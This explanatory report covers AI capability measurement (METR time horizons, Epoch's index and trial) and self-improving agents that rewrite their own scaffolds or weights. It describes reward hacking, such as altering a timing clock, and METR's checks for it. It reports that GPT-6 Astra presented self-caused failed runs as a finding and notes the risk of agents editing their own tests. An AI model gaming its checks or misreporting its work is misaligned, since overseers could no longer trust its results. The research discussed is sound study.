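The trend depends somewhat on which tasks METR uses. In January METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR's 95% interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days.

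METR's estimates also depend on its statistical choices. It first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14½ hours, then lowered that to about 12 hours in March after finding a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20% and for earlier ones by less.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. In November 2026, the blogger ErnestScribbler redid METR's calculation without treating the human times as exact (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of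 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. The reanalysis could not rule out a bias that grows with task length. If METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people, it recorded those tasks as shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper.

Tasks that take people ten times as long aren't always harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes people. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. So a model can get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

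GPT-4's horizon was in that flat stretch, so some of the rapid growth over the next two years reflects a smaller gain in ability than it appears to. The flat stretch can't explain the growth after that, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond it, at one hour. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a little less than a year later, a doubling roughly every 100 days. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's 95% interval, the doubling time would be about 145 days, still well below the long-run figure of 196.

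### Why the tasks ran out

The top of that interval is 66 hours. For this reason, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In January, she had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. By early March, that forecast already looked too conservative.

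The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. When a model passes most of the long tasks, METR has very few failures to fit a curve to. It then has to extend the curve past the data, where a small change in slope moves the 50% point by many hours.

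In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks, which is why the last row of the table says "at least". Writing longer tasks would help, but it is expensive. Four people attempting one 40-hour task would use 160 hours of skilled labour, and some of them would probably fail.

METR published a replacement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations of the abilities that matter for AI research and development. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology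 Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

METR included two tasks of that kind. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this second task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so the bar may be lower than actual usefulness.

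Training methods probably explain much of the difference. Developers have improved models at programming and mathematics mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check each attempt quickly, which helps explain why AI solved so many open mathematical problems in 2026. Nobody can check that quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

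### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't require anyone to time people. It uses item-response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, A. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted score is

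score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a steepness of 0.1, and two models (all the numbers here are invented):

| | Easy benchmark (D = 120) | Hard benchmark (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 140 | 88% | 27% |
| Model with ability 160 | 98% | 73% |

The easy benchmark hardly separates the two models, whereas the hard one separates them clearly. Epoch has a large table of models' benchmark scores, with many gaps, and uses a computer to search for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce the available scores. An old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks.

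Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, so if ability grows steadily, scores rise along the same S-shaped curve as in the odds calculation for FrontierMath.

Because the ECI combines so many tests, it has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it isn't tied to anything outside the benchmarks, whereas METR's measure is tied to hours of human work. An ECI score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch also computes the index for single fields, and the ranking of the top two models depends on the field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1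 scored 167.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without outside tools, possibly because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setup. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), which is too short a period to show a change of trend reliably. More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards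 Potential RSI in 2027*).

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, raises a deeper objection to all such statements. It argues that "twice as fast" needs a scale where each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI ability has this property. Compressing the top of the ECI scale would preserve every model's rank but could make the acceleration disappear. METR's hours look like a proper unit, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that they have the same problem.

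This seems right, and it is a good reason not to rely on a precise figure such as "twice". It is less persuasive against the claim that progress accelerated at all, because several measures that were built differently began rising faster at around the same time. That would be a strange coincidence if the scales were the only cause. But the measures all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so the safest conclusion is that progress sped up in those two fields. The evidence about other fields is much weaker.

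### How people misread the METR chart

METR's chart became famous in 2025 and 2026, and people have drawn conclusions from it that METR rejects. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, but the most common mistake is to think it means the AI works on its own for 12 hours. When an agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it can often write a program in one go where a person would write it bit by bit.

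METR has also had to explain that the 50% means something between always succeeding at half of the tasks of that length and having an even chance at each. On METR's earlier set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for users than an even chance at every task, because someone who learns which tasks the model can do may get a success rate well above 50%.

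A long task, in METR's sense, is one whose steps build on each other, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Some readers would prefer a 99% horizon, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR says measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a single broken task could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. That is an extrapolation from success rates well below 99%.

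The misreading with the largest consequences is that an eight-hour horizon would let AI do any job with an eight-hour day. METR gives three reasons why it wouldn't:

- The people METR times come to each task cold, like a freelancer or a new hire. An employee who already knows the project could do much more in eight hours.
- The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and security. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.
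- Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's tasks are "cleaner" than that, and its original research found that agents did worse on the messier ones.

### Passing the test and doing the work

METR tested the third point on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs in Python software, by keeping the task the same and changing who did the grading. The benchmark's scoring program passes a repair if the software then passes certain automatic tests. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, whether they would accept repairs that had passed. They would have rejected about half, according to METR's *Notes*. A repair can pass the tests and still be hard to read, or break something that the tests don't cover.

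An agent that scores 80% on the benchmark might therefore produce repairs that a project would use about 40% of the time. METR adds that more careful prompting or some human feedback could close part of this gap. The agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its author did not intend, causes a different kind of error. For example, if a task asks for a faster program and measures speed with a clock, an agent can get a perfect score by altering the clock without speeding anything up. METR looks for such cases in its runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR has also changed or withdrawn tasks that were too easy to hack.

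Cheating distorts METR's estimates most on long tasks, where it has the least data. There are only 31 of them, so if a model can cheat on one every time, its success rate on long tasks rises by about three percentage points, enough to move the time horizon noticeably. Longer runs are presumably also harder to review. Marking every hack as a failure errs in the other direction, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly.

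In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how coding agents perform in real use on the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of models after training.

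Ramez Naam, a technology writer, concludes from these figures and similar ones from Google that METR's chart is badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he extends METR's trend with the help of ECI scores and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

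The comparison is exaggerated. METR never measured a horizon of 26.7 hours, and a figure that long is well outside the range it considers reliable. When Naam makes a fairer comparison, using the ECI scores of the models the companies studied, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The 80% horizon is also a poor measure for real requests, some of which are impossible to fulfil because a file is missing or the idea was wrong. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect model would have an 80% horizon close to zero.

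It is fairer to compare 50% horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's real work. In the spring, METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more on clean tasks. This rough comparison, which uses different companies' models, suggests that the clean tasks overstate ability on real work by about eight times. If the horizon on clean tasks keeps doubling every 131 days and the horizon on real work grows at the same rate, ability on real work would lag by about 13 months. Naam disputes that the two grow at the same rate, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. Four months of data from one company can't settle this question, but it is probably the most important one to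 answer next.

### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, which compiles many of the benchmark results above, has tested AI on its own staff's work. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his tasks. It failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch then built a larger trial, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described in October.

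The tasks are ones that Epoch's staff do regularly, in five categories, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to find the background material, use tools and deliver a finished piece of work. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee, and the score is the percentage of those items that the model's work satisfies. At 100%, Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. Epoch tested six models in October, and on 17 November it published results for six models, including the newest versions from Anthropic and OpenAI.

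| Round | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |

Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which casts doubt on any plan to have models check each other.

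A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because models may collect the easy items on a rubric and miss the hard ones, as Hong and colleagues point out. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Most of the steps in such a report may be competent, but the conclusion is wrong, and a reader would have to check the set-up to discover why. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to follow, while a human designer made a simple one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement, much as METR found.

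The November scores also show that models with similar ECI scores can perform very differently on a particular kind of job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for first place on the index, but they are 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. A company choosing between them by their ECI scores would have missed that difference. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's gained none.

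The result that no model passed a single task is easy to overinterpret, because Epoch is one small research organisation and its work is more open-ended than most. Epoch also removes tasks from the trial once AI can do them. The trial originally included making a basic chart, but Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try, so Epoch dropped the task and now partly automates it in its daily work. Because the trial covers only tasks that AI still can't do to Epoch's standard, its average score is a poor measure of how much of the staff's work AI has already taken over.

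## What does it mean for AI to write and run its own code?

The faulty experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran in Epoch AI's trial, with settings that no person had checked, is a mild example of what worried Hinton in 2023. The model did not change itself in any way. Yet people use the same words, AI that "writes and runs its own code", for that kind of episode and for an AI that rebuilds itself. The phrase covers at least four activities:

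- A model writes code, and a person decides whether to run it.
- An agent writes code and runs it to finish a task that someone gave it.
- An agent rewrites its own scaffold, the ordinary program around the model.
- An AI system changes a model's weights or the process that trains them, whether the model is itself or a successor.

How much harm a mistake can do varies widely across these cases. A bad script can ruin a file. A bad change to a scaffold affects every task the agent does afterwards, and a bad change to training can affect every copy of a model.

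### What running the code adds

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program. The scaffold does that for it. Suppose someone asks an agent how many customers in a spreadsheet placed an order in March:

1. The scaffold sends the model the request, the file's location and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes a short program that counts the rows whose "date" column falls in March.
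3. The scaffold runs the program, which stops with an error because the file has no column with that name.
4. The scaffold adds the error message to the text the model sees. The model writes a one-line program to print the column names, and the scaffold runs it. The right name turns out to be "order_date".
5. The model corrects its first program, which now prints 412.
6. The model prints a few rows as a check and notices that some customers ordered twice. It changes the program to count each customer once, gets 371 and reports that number.

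Without the loop, the model would have had to guess the column's name, and the person would have found the error. Running code gives the model facts that weren't in its training or the request, and a chance to correct a wrong guess. But error messages only appear when a mistake stops the program. The figure of 412 was also wrong, and nothing flagged it. If the request had been to delete old orders, code with a similar flaw could have deleted the wrong records before anyone noticed.

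An agent needs very few tools to write and run its own code. The starting agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had two, one for running commands on a computer and one for viewing and editing files. With those it could do most of what a programmer does at a keyboard, including editing its own scaffold, the program that made it an agent. People normally decide what to change in a scaffold, but researchers have been trying to let the agent decide.

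### From proof to trial and error

The strictest design for a self-improving program is older than any chatbot. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that starts with an ordinary program for its task, a utility function and a proof searcher. The utility function scores how well things will go from now on, for example by the expected total of future rewards. The searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that

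expected utility after rewriting now > expected utility of carrying on unchanged.

The machine changes its code only after proving that doing so now has higher utility than continuing to search. The utility of continuing includes any better rewrite that the machine would find later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. The change can replace any of the machine's code, including the proof searcher. The machine's builder supplies the utility function and the axioms that describe the hardware and the surroundings.

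Many useful changes can't be proved useful. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many proofs that exist. For coding agents, the problem is more practical. Whether an extra testing tool would help an agent depends on how a language model reacts to it, and nobody knows how to prove that in advance. The later systems test changes instead of requiring proof. That makes the systems possible to build, but a change that passes a test may still be useless or harmful on anything the test leaves out.

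Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried the experimental version with GPT-4. They wrote a short program, the improver, that takes some code and a scoring function, asks GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself code, so they ran it on itself. If Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, then

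Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

where û scores an improver by how good the solutions are that it produces on a set of test problems.

GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods, such as keeping several candidates and combining the best. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver developed on one puzzle and tried it on five other problems. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, its solutions scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original improver's. On an assignment problem, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the process made the improver worse. The researchers noted that the language model never changed, so this was "not full recursive self-improvement".

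The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a whole coding agent. It keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, starting with the two-tool agent. In each round, it picks a parent, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more.

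After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real Python bugs, up from 20%. The new features were ones a human engineer might add. The agent could now edit a few lines without replacing the whole file, and it could make several attempts and have a model pick the best.

Zhang, Hu and their co-authors ran two controls. In the first, the original agent wrote all the changes, and the gains came early and then levelled off. This is decent evidence that the improved agents had become better at improving agents. In the second, each new version replaced the last, so a bad change made later progress harder. Two of the best version's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a system without an archive of earlier versions has trouble recovering from such dips.

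The headline gain is probably slightly overstated, because picking the best of 80 versions with a noisy test favours versions that scored well by luck. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 tasks but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, a gain about two-thirds as large.

### The successors of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a human-written routine to decide what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made this routine part of the program that the agent can edit. The change brought no advantage in coding, where the final score on Polyglot was 27%. It did help on other tasks, such as predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, where the score rose from 0 to 71% while the original Darwin Gödel Machine typically stayed at 0.

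The zero is misleading, because the starting agent failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. More interestingly, improvement routines developed on paper review and robotics also produced better agents for grading olympiad mathematics, where the original routine had made almost no progress. The agents had added features that are useful in any field, such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes worked.

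*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain from a scaffold alone. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt and asked for a fix. This system also lets the agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The final agent did just as well on all 225 tasks, so it had not merely adapted to those 60. Gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, the same scaffold raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%.

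Darzi, Balija and He (2026) got smaller gains from a similar search in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. They ran it 12 times for each combination of two models and two benchmarks, and scored the final agents only on tasks the search had not used. The average gains were four to eight points. The models and starting scaffolds differ from those in the other work, so these results don't refute a 42-point gain, but they seem a better guide to what one search will usually achieve.

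*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI agent which itself improves code by running experiments on it. The researchers work for Weco AI, the company that makes the agent. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, each of which had raised the agent's grade on data that the agent could not see. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which its engineers had spent two years developing. The final rewritten agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites.

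However, Weco's human-built agent proposed all the rewrites in that run. For the process to become self-reinforcing, the improved agent would have to be better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having an agent from the middle of the run and the human-built agent propose the rewrites, three times each. The average final grade was 0.780 with the mid-run agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. They called the result inconclusive, which seems right with so few runs, but the most direct test so far found no sign of the effect that runaway improvement would need.

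These systems differ in how much of themselves they could rewrite:

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | GPT-4 and the scoring function | Score on a puzzle with noisy data |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools and working methods | The model, the archive and the choice of parents | SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot |
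| Hyperagents | The agent and the routine that improves it | The model, the tests and, in the main runs, the choice of parents | Scores in coding, paper review and robotics |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The coding agent's scaffold | The model and the search rules | SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot |
| AIDE² | The research agent's search, memory and prompts | The models, the budget, the proposing agent and the rule for keeping rewrites | Hidden grades on AI research tasks |

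Researchers chose the measure in every row and had good reason to keep the agent from changing it. If an agent could edit its own test, the simplest way to raise its score would be to make the test easier.

### Changing the training or the weights

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, has improved software that Google uses to train its models. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (code that scores each candidate program). Language models propose changes to the program, which is the only part that can change. The evaluator ranks the candidates, and the best correct ones go back into a pool for further changes.

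According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It also made a key matrix-multiplication routine in the training of Gemini, Google's main model, 23% faster on average. This speedup applies only to the routine's share of the training time, so if the routine took up a tenth of that time, training would finish about 2% sooner. Gemini would learn the same things as before in less computing time.

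In self-adapting language models (SEAL), a model influences what it learns. It reads a passage and writes its own study material, and ordinary training then updates its weights on that material. The researchers test the updated model on questions without showing it the passage, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of material that led to good answers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and that the model's own material worked better than material from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model could choose its training data and some training settings, but the method for updating its weights stayed fixed, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, and the researchers chose the questions.

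In 2026 researchers gave agents a larger part of the job called post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and reason after it has learned from a huge body of text. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gave agents one graphics processor and ten hours to post-train small models. Supplying written workflows based on human experience raised one agent's score from 12 to 20. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 such attempts by leading agents. The agents could carry out the whole process, but they changed strategy between consecutive training runs only 2.1% of the time. Giving an agent a single instruction partway through produced scores up to 17 points higher than letting it continue on its own. Epoch AI similarly found that models settled for their first attempts at research tasks.

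The most literal case of an AI changing itself dates from November 2026. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights and to its graded answers on practice mathematics problems. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out every change and write it as code. It could test its edits on practice problems, and the researchers' software checked its chosen edit on problems it could not see. The model then submitted the edit or withdrew it. Over eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best submitted edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to about 64%.

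That edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting throughout much of the network. The original model often kept writing until it reached the length limit, and on one problem it repeated a sentence 549 times. The edited model reached the limit less often, so most of the gain seems to come from finishing answers, with little sign that the model learned new mathematics.

The result is still remarkable because the model worked out where to intervene in its own network. It also partly repaired a copy of itself after the researchers overwrote some of the copy's weights with noise. The repair raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. Two smaller models in the same family added random noise to their own weights and broke themselves. One of them submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

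Each session began from the original weights, so an improved model never edited itself again. In the system that *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes, every accepted edit changes the model that writes the next one, and an edit is accepted only if it passes a fixed outside check. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code gave a small open model an ability it lacked, exact addition, by writing it into the model's weights with the help of a manual of procedures. The agent succeeded in all ten official sessions for numbers of up to 30 digits, although it could test the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits.

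### When a new scaffold amounts to a new mind

Most of these systems did not change the model itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to reverse, while changes to the model's weights are slower and last across tasks.

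A scaffold is separate from the model inside it, and the best evidence is that the same scaffold can work with a different model. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the final scaffold, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, up from 19% in the original one. The newer model's weights were the same in both tests, so the improvement came from the scaffold's better tools and routine. Going back to the original scaffold would undo the gain. The model also limits what a scaffold can achieve. GPT-3.5, for example, made its own improver worse.

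The distinction matters less to someone who uses an agent or has to defend against one. A rise from 51% to 93% on programming tasks is a large change in what the system can do, wherever it came from. Memory also makes the distinction less clear, because an agent that saves notes on what worked and reads them before each task will behave differently next month even if its weights stay the same. A change to the weights can also be shallow. Qwen's best edit to itself mostly helped it stop writing in time, and an instruction in the scaffold might have had some of the same effect.

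Some systems can now change both the scaffold and the weights. *SIA* (2026) describes an agent that can choose at each step whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the weights. *BaseRSI* (2026) writes improvements to a model's scaffold into its weights, so deleting the scaffold no longer restores the old agent.

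## How much of AI research does AI already do?

Most of the self-improvement experiments of 2025 and 2026 were small, with agents rewriting a modest program or model over a few days. AI companies now use agents for much of the everyday work of building their best models. At the leading companies, AI writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose what to study and interpret the results. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. But when researchers have had AI do a whole research project alone, the results have usually been poor.

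### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff added to the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

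The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic itself calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there are good reasons to discount the estimate. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report offered little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster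 when it had made them about 20% slower.

Some of the new output is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had left the errors alone until fixing them became cheap, so it presumably valued the fixes at less than four years of an engineer's salary.

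### What eightfold code implies about research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. He wanted to know the researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. He started from a standard formula in economics:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and "everything else" includes thinking, reading, planning and talking to colleagues. Kwa set β at one half. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

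The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work, and Kwa checked what happens if that is wrong. If code and thinking were useful only in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding would only let researchers move the coding half of their week over to thinking. They could then use at most twice as much code as before, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much. If code could instead replace most other work, researchers would spend about 95% of their time coding, and an eightfold rise in code would require each hour of coding to produce only 4.2 times as much. The uplift would then be about 3.1. For most cases in between, it stays close to 2.8.

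So the answer hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. It depends much more on β, which Kwa chose because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. It also depends on whether a line of code is worth what it used to be. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although the estimate comes from only ten people. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold. Putting both numbers into Kwa's formula gives a wide range of uplifts:

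| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if code rose 8-fold | Uplift if code really rose 4.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period and he sees little sign that the newer models are much wordier.

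Kwa worries more about useless code. He mentions colleagues at METR who used AI to build a tool they would never have written by hand, which draws a map of all the tasks in a project. His calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, but some may write more code simply because it has become fun. One reader of his note objected that faster coding had let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

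After these corrections, Kwa's central guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. He says others at METR disagree. His guess seems reasonable, but the table shows that a different assumption about β could easily lower it to less than 2.

Even if an uplift estimate is accurate, research as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up from labour is the uplift raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, which fits reasonably well with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress.

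### Rating the work from AL0 to AL5

Writing code is only part of research, so a better measure would cover the other parts too. In June 2026 Epoch AI proposed one, modelled on the task lists that economists use to track automation. It divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and then into more than sixty tasks. Each task is rated from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it.

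Anthropic adopted the scale three months later in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The levels run from AL0, where AI is not involved, through stages where AI assists, collaborates and leads, to AL5, where AI does the work without people. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic built its index. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels of AI involvement.

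In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

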